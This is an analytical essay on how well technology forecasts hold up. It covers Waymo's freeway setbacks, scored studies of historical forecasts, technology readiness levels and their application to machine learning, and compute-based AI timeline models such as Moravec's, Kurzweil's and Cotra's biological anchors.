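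Bets are a useful record of disagreements about timing because somebody has to settle them. In 2010, the journalist Timothy Lee bet his friend Ryan Avent about the future of autonomous vehicles. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that he won when the bet came due in March 2026. He doesn't repeat the terms in his announcement, so we can't tell from the result alone how far off Avent was.

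Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). By its own calculation, its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. The sample is large, but Waymo's scale is still small by national standards, since Americans drive 270 million miles about every 45 minutes. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.5 million rides in California in September, the busiest month so far. Waymo's cars carried no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove.

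Freeways have been the hardest part, even though Dickmanns demonstrated freeway driving first. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" when the company's freeway service began in November 2025, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 after cars tried to drive through construction sites, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November three cars drove into another closed construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide.

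Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* explains why a robotaxi that works well in a city can fail on a freeway. When the car can't interpret a situation at 15 to 40 kilometres an hour, it can usually brake, but at 100 it needs much more room to stop, and a remote operator may not respond in time. Waymo had adjusted where its cars could drive to reduce the risk, but three days later they entered closed lanes three more times.

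The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*), and it will lift the ban only once Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. The cars may well be safer than human drivers on average, though most of the miles behind that average were presumably on city streets. But the department was worried about one failure that could kill construction workers. In California, the department and the state's Public Utilities Commission decide where robotaxis may operate, and city officials have almost no say. So when self-driving cars are mature enough for freeway travel depends partly on what two agencies will accept, which nobody could have inferred from Waymo's crash statistics.

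### What the scored forecasts show

A few researchers have checked old forecasts in bulk. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. They judged about 45% accurate. The best forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and the worst included human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives.

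Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, interprets them as expecting 90 to 95% of the list to come true. They also gave odds of up to five to one in favour of innovations on a second, "less likely" list, which implies that they gave each innovation on the main list a probability above 83%.

About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in the other fields. Albright attributed this to computing already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. This is some of the best evidence that maturity-based forecasting can work, and AI belongs to the field where the forecasts did best. But the correct forecasts were mostly about computers existing and people using them, not about how much they would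 change the economy.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) studied the timing of forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, which came out of a project for the US Department of Defense. For the project's larger 2012 sample, analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and were able to check 1,055 of them (New Space Economy, *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology*, 2026). Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 would pass if the event came between 2007 and 2013. About 38 or 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though the test allowed them more years of error.

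They also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best at predicting when. This fits the Media Lab's record well, since its researchers correctly predicted which technologies would arrive, but the prices of screens and batteries would have been a better guide to when.

Kott and Perconti (2018) report the most optimistic result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts of what military technology would be like in 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, including a novel. Between four and ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast's accuracy from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technologies did better, averaging 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and other physical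 technologies.

This result can be reconciled with a 14% success rate because the two studies scored different things. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if anyone in an advanced country had a tested system, was selling one or was using one experimentally by 2020, no matter how much earlier it had appeared. A robot scout vehicle that arrived in 2005 would count as a success for a forecast made in 1996. Fye and colleagues would have marked that forecast wrong because the vehicle came at least seven years too soon. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available", and they acknowledge that they didn't count technologies that nobody had predicted. Their study gives reason to trust long-range forecasts about which military technologies will exist by a given year, but little evidence on how well forecasters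 predict when each will appear.

Dan Luu (2022), in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, found a much worse record among professional futurists. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions himself. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% for accuracy, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7%, and Patrick Dixon, the best of those with enough clear predictions to grade, 10%. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. By 2016, 15 years later, he had postponed the date by 18 years, to 2029.

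Luu's explanation is that the futurists apply one big idea, usually exponential growth, to everything. Around 2000, Kurzweil expected computing progress to accelerate, although chip engineers already thought the recent pace was temporary and undergraduates were learning why. People who knew a field in depth did better in Luu's grading, but he picked them from memory, so he may have remembered the ones who turned out to be right. Karnofsky judged an earlier group of forecasters, including the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, less harshly. On his blog Cold Takes, he concluded that they were fallible but not guessing blindly, though he acknowledged that there is no clear benchmark for a good score.

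Whether studies find that forecasts lean early or late therefore depends partly on how they measure errors. Albright, Luu, and Kott and Perconti mostly checked claims that something would exist by a certain date, which can fail only by being too early. Fye and colleagues measured errors in both directions and found forecasts as likely to overestimate the wait as to underestimate it. Even so, a forecaster who errs equally often in each direction may be too early on average, because a technology forecast to arrive in twenty years can arrive at most twenty years before the forecast date, but it can arrive sixty years after it, or never.

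It is less clear how quickly accuracy falls as the time horizon lengthens. Open Philanthropy had scored 743 of its own predictions about its grants by March 2022 and saw no clear relationship between accuracy and time horizon. But its staff chose what to predict, and may have attempted long-range forecasts only when the question was easy. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reexamined the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic experts, which people often cite as proof that forecasts become worthless after five years. Muehlhauser found a smaller decline than he had assumed. The experts' forecasts weren't very good even one or two years ahead, when they accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes, and this fell to about 13% for longer forecasts, usually three to five years ahead.

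### Why the famous cases mislead

Most arguments about technology forecasting still rely on a few stories, and nearly all of these arguments include Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine". People repeat that story because he was spectacularly wrong. They don't repeat stories about experts who were rightly skeptical, such as the physiologists who doubted in 1967 that humans would be hibernating by 2000. *Failures in technology forecasting?* argues that someone who searches for expert blunders will find four good ones whether experts are right 1% of the time or 99%, so finding them is hardly evidence of how reliable experts are. Success stories are also selected by outcome. Gwern chose smartphones and virtual reality as examples knowing that they had eventually succeeded.

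Another problem is that "arrival" can be defined in many ways. In 1964 forecasters predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that this came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. On the same Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, his supporters credit him with 86% accuracy and Luu with 7%. A gap that large must come mostly from how generously the grader reads each prediction, not from disagreement about the facts. Depending on the definition, self-driving cars arrived in 1987, 2007, 2020 or 2024, or have not arrived yet, so someone arguing that forecasts were too early or too late can pick the date that suits the argument.

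Forecasts that something won't happen are the hardest to judge. A prediction that a technology will never come can be proved wrong but never proved right, so people hear only about the failures. Adding a date solves this in principle, but most scoring systems handle such forecasts badly. Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up to the study by Fye and colleagues, which included an old forecast that correctly predicted fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. But the researchers were measuring how many years each forecast was off by, which makes no sense for a forecast that something won't happen, and they gave many such forecasts an error of zero years.

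A rare study that treated both kinds of forecast equally began in 1981 with eighteen scenarios for mental health care. The forecasters expected nine of them to happen within thirty years and did not expect the other nine to. Kott and Perconti report that thirteen of the eighteen forecasts were correct, a result that coin tosses would match or beat about one time in twenty.

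## Do technology readiness levels predict when a technology will be ready?

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) give forecasters a standard way to state how mature a technology must be, but it's less clear that they help predict when it will get there. NASA created the scale to address disagreements between its researchers and mission planners about whether new devices were ready to fly. It runs from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where a system has worked successfully in operation. The scale had seven levels when NASA first published it in 1989 and nine by 1995. The Pentagon, the US Department of Energy and the European Commission have since adopted it.

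### Nine steps to GPS

Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley (2012), in *It’s All Rocket Science*, match an event in the history of satellite navigation to each level.

| Level | What has happened | In the history of GPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers know the basic principles | Physicists work out Sputnik's orbit from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, and one sees that a known orbit would reveal the listener's position |
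| 2 | Somebody has a concept or application | Transit, the first satellite navigation system |
| 3 | Experiments support the concept | Timation, the first to work in three dimensions |
| 4 | Parts work in the laboratory | Early Air Force and Navy satellites |
| 5 | Parts work in a realistic environment | Receivers work with simulated satellites |
| 6 | A prototype works in a realistic environment | A first-generation GPS satellite works with receivers |
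| 7 | A prototype works in the real operating environment | Three second-generation satellites work with receivers |
| 8 | The complete system passes its tests | Enough satellites are in orbit for initial service |
| 9 | The system proves itself in use | A full constellation of 24 satellites |

Satellite navigation took almost four decades to move up the readiness levels. Sputnik went up in 1957, the first GPS satellite in 1978, and the Air Force declared GPS fully operational in 1995.

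Transit is at level 2 in this table, but American submarines were using it to fix their positions by the mid-1960s, so it was at level 9 for that use. A submarine could wait for a satellite to pass overhead, while a fighter pilot needs to know position and height continuously. A readiness level, like maturity, therefore applies only to a stated use.

A system is only as ready as its least ready part. If a navigation system's satellites work in orbit but its receivers work only on a laboratory bench, the system is at level 4. Langley's aeroplane of 1903 had an excellent engine, but its pilot had never flown, so the engine did not raise the level of the whole system. The rule works only if the engineers' list of parts is complete, and Langley's list was incomplete.

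### Weapons that start too early

The longest-running evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) urged the Pentagon to mature new technologies before building them into weapons, as leading commercial firms did with their products. It recommended that they reach at least level 7 first.

GAO then compared programmes that had started with mature technologies with those that hadn't. The 2006 edition of GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* covered 52 programmes, and research and development costs had grown by an average of 34.9% in those that started with immature technologies. The 2007 edition covered 62 weapon systems and found cost growth of 32.3% where the technologies were immature at the start and 2.6% where they were mature.

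The gap is large, but immaturity may not have caused all of it. Only 16% of the systems began with fully mature technologies, which would be about ten programmes, and they were probably less ambitious than the rest. Unlike a new army truck, a new stealth bomber can't start with proven parts, and it would be likely to run over budget for other reasons too.

In 2026, 27 years after its first report, GAO was still giving the same advice. It assessed 104 of the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes and found that almost half of those on a fast-track route had entered it with immature technologies, as it had found in earlier assessments. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026), GAO recommended that programmes start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

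### Late spacecraft

These cost figures don't show how late anything was. Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, studied delay directly in 28 NASA programmes. For each one they took the readiness level at the start and the relative schedule slippage, which is the extra time the programme took divided by the time its managers had planned. Programmes that started at level 4 overran by 78% on average. The average was 57% at level 5, 20% at level 6, 19% at level 7 and 7% at level 8. A simple curve fits these averages well:

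slippage = 8.29 × *e*^(−0.56 × TRL)

By this formula, each extra level at the start cuts the expected overrun by about 43%.

Individual programmes varied far more than the averages suggest. At every level, at least one programme finished almost on time. Dubos and colleagues also fitted a curve to the worst overruns, which gives an overrun of about 209% at level 4. So a programme that starts at level 4 with a five-year plan would take about nine years on average, but could take anywhere from about five years to more than fifteen.

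The first curve accounts for 94% of the variation (an R² of 0.94), but only among five averages, not among the 28 programmes. Conrow challenged the analysis in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (2011). His own regression on the same NASA data had an R² of only 0.26, according to El-Khoury and Kenley in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (2014). If he is right, the starting level accounts for about a quarter of the variation in delay. That is still useful to a manager, but most of the variation must come from other factors, such as the complexity of the spacecraft or changes to what it must do.

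Slippage also measures how wrong the planners were, and they had presumably already allowed for some immaturity. The NASA study is therefore better evidence about how wide a forecaster's error bars should be than about what date to forecast. In testimony that Dubos and colleagues quote, GAO went further and said that nobody can estimate how long a satellite system will take while its critical technologies are still at an early stage of discovery and invention.

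### Years from one level to the next

The usual source for actual durations is a 1999 study by Peisen and colleagues, who interviewed NASA staff about how long 19 aeronautical technologies had spent on each step. El-Khoury and Kenley reprint the whole table. Twelve of the technologies reached level 9, and the table covers the other seven only up to level 6. The twelve took a median of about 14 years to go through all the levels, ranging from 3.4 years for the Surface Movement Advisor, a system for managing aircraft on the ground, to 47 years for the tiltrotor, an aircraft with rotors that swivel.

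Forecasters usually assess a technology when it is already partway up the scale and want to know how much longer it will take. After reaching level 6, at which a prototype has worked in a realistic environment, these twelve technologies took another 1.3 to 19 years, with a median of a little over five.

El-Khoury and Kenley calculated how much the remaining time varied at each level. The standard deviation was above ten years up to level 5 and fell to 5.6 years at level 6, and they took this as support for GAO's advice to wait. But the sample is small, and one aircraft, the tiltrotor, accounts for nearly all of the fall because it took 22 years to get from level 5 to level 6. Without it, the standard deviation is 4.6 years at level 5 and 4.4 at level 6.

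A technology's early speed was also a poor guide to its later speed. Up to about level 5, technologies that got through one step quickly tended to get through the next one quickly too. But how quickly they got through the early steps had little relation to how quickly they got through those after level 6, perhaps because researchers had by then handed the work to product developers. The supercritical wing, shaped to reduce drag near the speed of sound, went from level 1 to level 7 in six and a half years, about a year per step, but then took twelve years to reach level 8.

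El-Khoury and Kenley tried twelve ways of forecasting the remaining steps. The best used each technology's own history and reduced the error by only 15% compared with assuming the median for every technology. They think even this gain could be luck, and suggest using the median until there is more data.

The durations are rough because people were recalling events from years before. For example, a graphite-fibre part for jet engines is listed as taking 1.9 years for each of its eight steps, probably because someone divided the total by eight. The sample also leaves out every technology that its developers abandoned, so 14 years is the typical time only for technologies that succeeded.

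Crépin and colleagues compared NASA's figures with Department of Energy projects for stabilising nuclear materials and concluded that the timelines were very similar. But the nuclear projects had used a different maturity scale. The researchers tested 33 ways of converting the scores into readiness levels and judged them by how well the resulting times matched NASA's, so the similarity is weak evidence that the same timetable holds in another industry. Planners still use such data. *Using TRLs to Predict the Future* describes a method that uses past transition times to simulate many possible schedules for American nuclear weapons programmes.

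### Ordered but uneven

It is tempting to read level 6 as two thirds of the way to level 9. But the numbers only put the stages in order, and El-Khoury and Kenley point out that letters would do just as well. Conrow once asked experts to compare the levels in pairs and fitted a curve to their answers:

adjusted level = 0.346 + 0.012 × TRL³

On the scale derived from the experts' answers, level 6 scores about 2.9 and level 9 about 9, so level 6 is only a third of the way up. El-Khoury and Kenley doubt that it means much for experts to call one level two and a half times as mature as another. They would rather ask about something measurable, such as the odds of finishing on schedule. Even so, the experts' answers are a useful warning against treating a working prototype as nearly finished.

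A readiness level also doesn't measure how fast a technology is advancing. It records what engineers have already done, and a technology at level 6 may take longer and cost more to finish than another at level 2. In a GAO timeline that Crépin and colleagues reproduce, Ford's voice controls for cars stayed somewhere between levels 3 and 5 from 1983 to 1993. Ford then realised that fast processors and cheap memory had become available, and that drivers wanted more features with less distraction. The controls were at level 8 by 1995 and in Jaguars by the 1999 model year. Anyone who checked their readiness level in 1992 would have thought the technology had stalled, and the price of memory chips would have been a much better guide to when it would be ready.

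### Why a learned system can fall back

Hardware normally keeps its level as long as nobody changes the design or the use. In the version of NASA's definitions printed in the National Academies' *Grading NASA's Solar System Exploration Program*, an upgrade such as a new engine for a proven launch vehicle starts at the level the engine itself has reached, rather than level 9.

A machine-learning system's readiness level can fall even if nobody changes the system. To build a system that recognises tumours, engineers train a model on examples, adjusting it until its answers match the correct ones. The model may come to rely on anything in the examples that helps, including the colour balance of one hospital's scanner. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the same tissue produces different numbers, and the relationship the model learned may no longer hold. Engineers call this data drift. Concept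 drift occurs when the right answer for a given input changes, as when criminals adopt the spending habits of honest customers and a fraud detector stops catching them.

Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, designed a version of the scale to address this problem. It runs from level 0, for theory, to 9, for a deployed system whose owners monitor it for drift. One of their examples is a record card for software that classifies brain cancers with over 97% accuracy. According to the card, users who change the source of the images will have to retrain the whole model.

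Their scale also lets a technology move back to an earlier level, which they call a switchback. A team that has built a proof of concept at level 4 may return to level 2 for more research. Any change to a deployed system sends it back to level 7 or earlier. At level 7, engineers integrate the system with the systems around it and test them together. A system for spotting defects in manufactured parts went from level 9 back to level 4, partly because each new setting upset the balance between false alarms and missed defects. A forecaster who assumes steady progress up the scale doesn't account for these returns to earlier levels.

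Browne and Bailey make a similar complaint about military AI in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025). A target-recognition system could reach level 7 in a field demonstration on a clear day and then fail in fog. GPS also fails when someone jams the signal, but engineers can usually list the conditions a receiver needs. It is hard to know in advance which conditions will make a learned system fail.

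Browne and Bailey would keep staged levels but add five gates. A system would need goals that match its commanders' intentions, test results that justify confidence, proper oversight, suitable data and trained operators. Some of these gates are about the organisation, and organisations have their own readiness scales. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, summarise related work with defence experts in which some commercial products at level 9 on the ordinary scale scored as low as 1 after the researchers applied similar gates. A gap that large suggests that the two scales measure different things.

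### Readiness against generality

Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, working for the European Commission's AI Watch project, plotted the readiness of AI technologies against their generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks each is meant to handle. According to Vasquez and colleagues, only narrow applications reached high readiness. A technology could be near the top of the readiness scale for one controlled task while its general version was still in basic research.

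That work came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A chatbot that huge numbers of people use every day for many different purposes seems to break the pattern. It has clearly proved itself in operation for drafting letters, but the old trade-off may well remain for more demanding uses, because a system that works on average across thousands of purposes may not be dependable for a particular one.

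Vasquez and colleagues tried to automate the grading. Their classifier, RAIL, gives a written description of an AI project to several language models. One rates how realistic the tests were and proposes a level. Six others each check for one kind of stated weakness, such as poor data or unclear legal rights to use it, and can cap the level at 6 or 4. An ordinary program takes the lowest of these numbers, so impressive test results can't outweigh a serious gap. A project in a regulated field can't get above 7 without certification. A last model can lower the result but not raise it.

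Vasquez and colleagues tested their method on ten graduate theses. The average level was 4.7 when a single language model used NASA's original scale, 6.2 when it used the AI Watch version, and 4.5 with the full panel. A thesis on detecting tomatoes got a 4, a 7 and a 4, respectively. There were no expert grades to compare these scores with, but they reasonably doubt the higher ones, which would mean that many of the student projects were working prototypes in real use. One thesis got a 7 for reconstructing a single object with a real camera.

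This much disagreement is a serious problem for a forecaster. In NASA's aeronautics sample, the typical technology took between four and five years to get from level 4 to level 7, so two people who read the same thesis could forecast dates years apart solely because they assigned different readiness levels.

### What level is a general model?

Two of RAIL's rules matter for general-purpose models. First, a project that claims to be general is rated on the evidence for that claim, so its level is usually lower than it would be for only the tasks its developers tested. Second, a product doesn't get the readiness level of a ready-made model inside it, so a pharmacy assistant built on a language model starts near the bottom of the scale, even if many people already use that model to write emails.

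This makes sense for the pharmacy, but it means the language model has no level of its own. It might be at level 9 for drafting emails, 7 for answering a bank's customers and 3 for dispensing drugs. People also found unexpected uses for GPS, such as steering tractors and timestamping trades, but these all relied on position and time, which its designers had specified from the start. Nobody writes a comparable specification for a general model. Its developers learn what it can do partly by releasing it and watching what people try, which is one reason forecasters track benchmarks and time horizons instead of readiness levels.

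A general model can also change the readiness of many technologies at once. If a language model is the least ready part of a thousand different products, a better model could raise the readiness level of all of them in the same week. By Lavin and colleagues' rule, the new model would also send every product already in service back to level 7 for testing. The durations in NASA's table come from technologies that mostly matured separately, so they are a poor guide to the timing of either change.

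Forecasters could still use the scale for transformative AI if they named the use they expect to drive the transition. For AI that does AI research, level 7 would be a prototype doing real work in a working laboratory, and level 9 would be a system the laboratory had relied on for some time. But if people discover the decisive use only after a model's release, nobody will have assigned it a level beforehand.

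## How did forecasts of AI from computing power go wrong?

Forecasters can't assign a readiness level to a use of AI that nobody has thought of yet, but they can work out how much computing power a dollar buys. For about fifty years, some of the best-known forecasts of AI have treated a lack of computing power as what holds the technology back. Most of these forecasters estimated how much computing the human brain does, worked out when computers would do as much at a reasonable price, and expected human-level AI at about that time.

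### From the retina to the 2020s

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took up this approach in the early 1970s because his computers were far too slow to interpret images from a robot's cameras. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser John McCarthy thought existing machines were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. Most of the field seems to have agreed with McCarthy, judging by Michie's poll.

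Over the next decade, Moravec pushed his forecast back by about forty years, mostly because he came to expect AI researchers to have much less money. In 1974 he estimated that the brain performed about a trillion operations a second, and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could match it in ten years. By the mid-1980s he had raised his estimate to ten trillion and no longer believed anybody would pay for such an effort, so he asked instead when a $10,000 computer would be fast enough, and got 2020 or 2030.

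Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, because biologists understand what the retina does and engineers had written programs that do something similar. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so it does the work of a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so Moravec put its computing power at 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

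He expected a computer that fast to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He thought supercomputers would reach that speed sooner, but doubted that anyone would devote a $20 million machine to imitating one person when millions of real people were available. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he stated the underlying assumption: "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power."

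The hardware part of this forecast has held up very well. In 2025 a graphics card with a list price of $999 did about 56 trillion operations a second at ordinary precision, and several times more at the low precision that AI models can use. Whether Moravec was right about AI is harder to say, because people disagree about what he predicted. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) says Moravec forecast human-level AI for about 2010. But in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain in about 2010 and a $1,000 computer to do so by 2030. He thought AI would have to wait for cheap machines, so 2030 seems the fairer reading of his forecast, and that date looks far more plausible in 2026 than it did in 2010.

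Kurzweil put the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, yet arrived at a similar date. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, fitted this curve to a century of data on how many calculations a second $1,000 would buy:

calculations per second = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The exponent in Kurzweil's curve itself grows exponentially, so the factor by which computers improve rises each year. The curve reaches 10¹⁶ around 2023, by which time computing power per dollar should have been more than doubling every year. It was improving by roughly 35 to 60% a year, and the 2025 graphics card was nearly two hundred times too slow at ordinary precision. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil also predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the "Singularity" would come in 2045.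 Even if his dates for AI turn out to be about right, the price trend behind them was wrong.

Both men were mainly estimating the computing power needed to run a mind, but training a modern AI takes far more computing power than running it. Moravec foresaw part of this. He expected factories to train robots on supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computers inside the robots, and then copy the result into every machine, but he set the difference far too low. OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. A computer matching Moravec's estimate of the brain would have needed about thirty years to perform them.

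### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, based her forecast in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) on the computation needed to train a transformative model. She first estimated how much it would take with the algorithms of 2020, then asked when somebody would be able to afford it.

Her central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ operations a second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many, or 10¹⁶, because the algorithms of 2020 seemed cruder than the brain's. Judging by existing neural networks, such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It would need roughly ten training examples for each parameter, or 3 × 10¹⁵ in total. If each example lasts one second, training takes about 3 × 10³¹ operations.

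But one second per example may be far too short. Somebody learning to run a company has to wait months to find out whether a decision was good. Cotra called this wait the effective horizon, and its length was her biggest source of uncertainty. If each example lasts a few months instead of a second, the computing requirement is about ten million times larger.

She also considered three comparisons that don't depend on the horizon in this way, and gave each possibility a weight.

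| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A thousand times what a brain computes while growing up | About 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from examples lasting seconds or minutes | About 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The model has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | Between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Examples last hours or days | Between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ | 30% |
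| Long horizon | Examples last months or years | About 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computing done by our ancestors' nervous systems | About 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes even more | Above 10⁴¹ | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra treated the average ancestor as roughly equivalent to a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 operations a second. Multiplying that rate by about 10²¹ animals and a billion years gives the figure in the table. She said she had spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

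She also ruled out requirements below 10²³ operations and discounted those up to 10²⁷. If a training run of a size already common in 2020 could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have done it, or at least have made a lot of money trying. This adjustment removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime anchor and 10% under the short-horizon one.

To turn the requirement into a date, she needed three rates of change. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion by 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it approached 1% of the country's GDP. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral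 Codex Ten, the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* makes clear that these are dates for when the required computation becomes affordable. Cotra's model generously assumes no lag between when the training run becomes affordable and when AI transforms the world, but critics have mostly objected to other parts of her forecast.

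### Why the growth rate matters so much

If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the wait is easy to calculate:

years = log(required effective compute ÷ current effective compute) ÷ log(annual growth factor)

If the requirement is 10³⁵ operations, near the middle of Cotra's range, then the gap in 2020 was twelve factors of ten, because GPT-3 took 10²³. Growth of 3.6-fold a year adds 0.556 factors of ten annually, so closing the gap takes 12 ÷ 0.556, or about 21.6 years. With 10.7-fold growth, it takes 12 ÷ 1.029, or about 11.7 years.

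| Annual growth in effective compute | Years to close a gap of 10¹² | Change in the date if the requirement is wrong by a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30.2 | 7.5 years |
| 3.6-fold | 21.6 | 5.4 years |
| 10.7-fold | 11.7 | 2.9 years |

So a forecaster can misjudge the computing power required by a factor of a thousand and still be only three to eight years out, but a mistake about the growth rate stretches or shrinks the entire wait. This is why strange-looking anchors can produce a usable forecast, and why someone checking the forecast should spend more time on the growth rate than on the anchors.

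The computing requirement still matters when the uncertainty about it is large enough. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra's combined estimate spans more than twenty orders of magnitude, and expresses doubt that it should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. Crossing twenty orders of magnitude takes 36 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, and still takes 19 years at 10.7-fold.

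### Crox's reassessment

Alexander revisited the forecast in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thought a median in the 2050s was no longer plausible, and Cotra had already moved hers to about 2040 by 2022. Tom Davidson had published a later version of the model in 2023, adding the effect of AI speeding up AI research. To find out what went wrong, Alexander used a 2025 reassessment in which John Crox compared that version's inputs with what actually happened.

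Crox's data came from the research group Epoch AI. According to Alexander, the physical computing power used to train the leading models had grown 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms had made each unit of it three times as effective each year. Effective compute therefore grew about 10.7-fold a year. Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but the actual figure was about 200%. At 200% a year, efficiency grows 243-fold in five years, compared with less than fourfold at 30%.

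Cotra had warned readers that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component of her forecast. Her chief source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 to see how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model. The computation required had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency had grown by about 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could work directly on improving their score on an image test but couldn't directly optimise the training of a transformative model that didn't exist yet.

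Her reasoning was sensible, but she adjusted the study's figure in the wrong direction. According to Alexander, later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and that it is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by then. Using the study's figure unchanged would have fixed only part of the error, shortening a 21.6-year wait to about 18 years with Alexander's figure of 3.6-fold for total growth.

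The 3.6-fold figure is in doubt. Crox put the growth that Davidson originally expected at about 2.5-fold a year, and Cotra's assumptions support the lower number. Her rates for spending, chip prices and algorithms after 2025 multiply to about 1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32, or 2.5. Davidson's settings gave a similar total, with spending on training nearly doubling each year, algorithms improving by about a quarter and chips hardly improving. Alexander may have added a normal improvement in chip prices to those settings, which would give about 3.5-fold. But he also gives 3.6-fold as the actual growth of physical computing power, so he may have repeated that figure by mistake. A mistake seems slightly more likely, because a 10¹²-fold gap closes around 2050 at 2.5-fold growth, which is close to Cotra's median, and around 2042 at 3.6-fold growth.

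If Cotra and Davidson expected total growth of 2.5-fold a year, they underestimated the construction of data centres as well as progress in algorithms. They expected algorithms to contribute 1.3-fold of that growth, which leaves about 1.9-fold a year for physical computing power. It grew 3.6-fold. Alexander thinks they were close on spending and chip prices and went badly wrong only on algorithms. He is still right that algorithms were the biggest single mistake. Correcting only that input would have cut the wait from 30 years to about 16 on the 2.5-fold figure, or from 21.6 to 13 on Alexander's figure.

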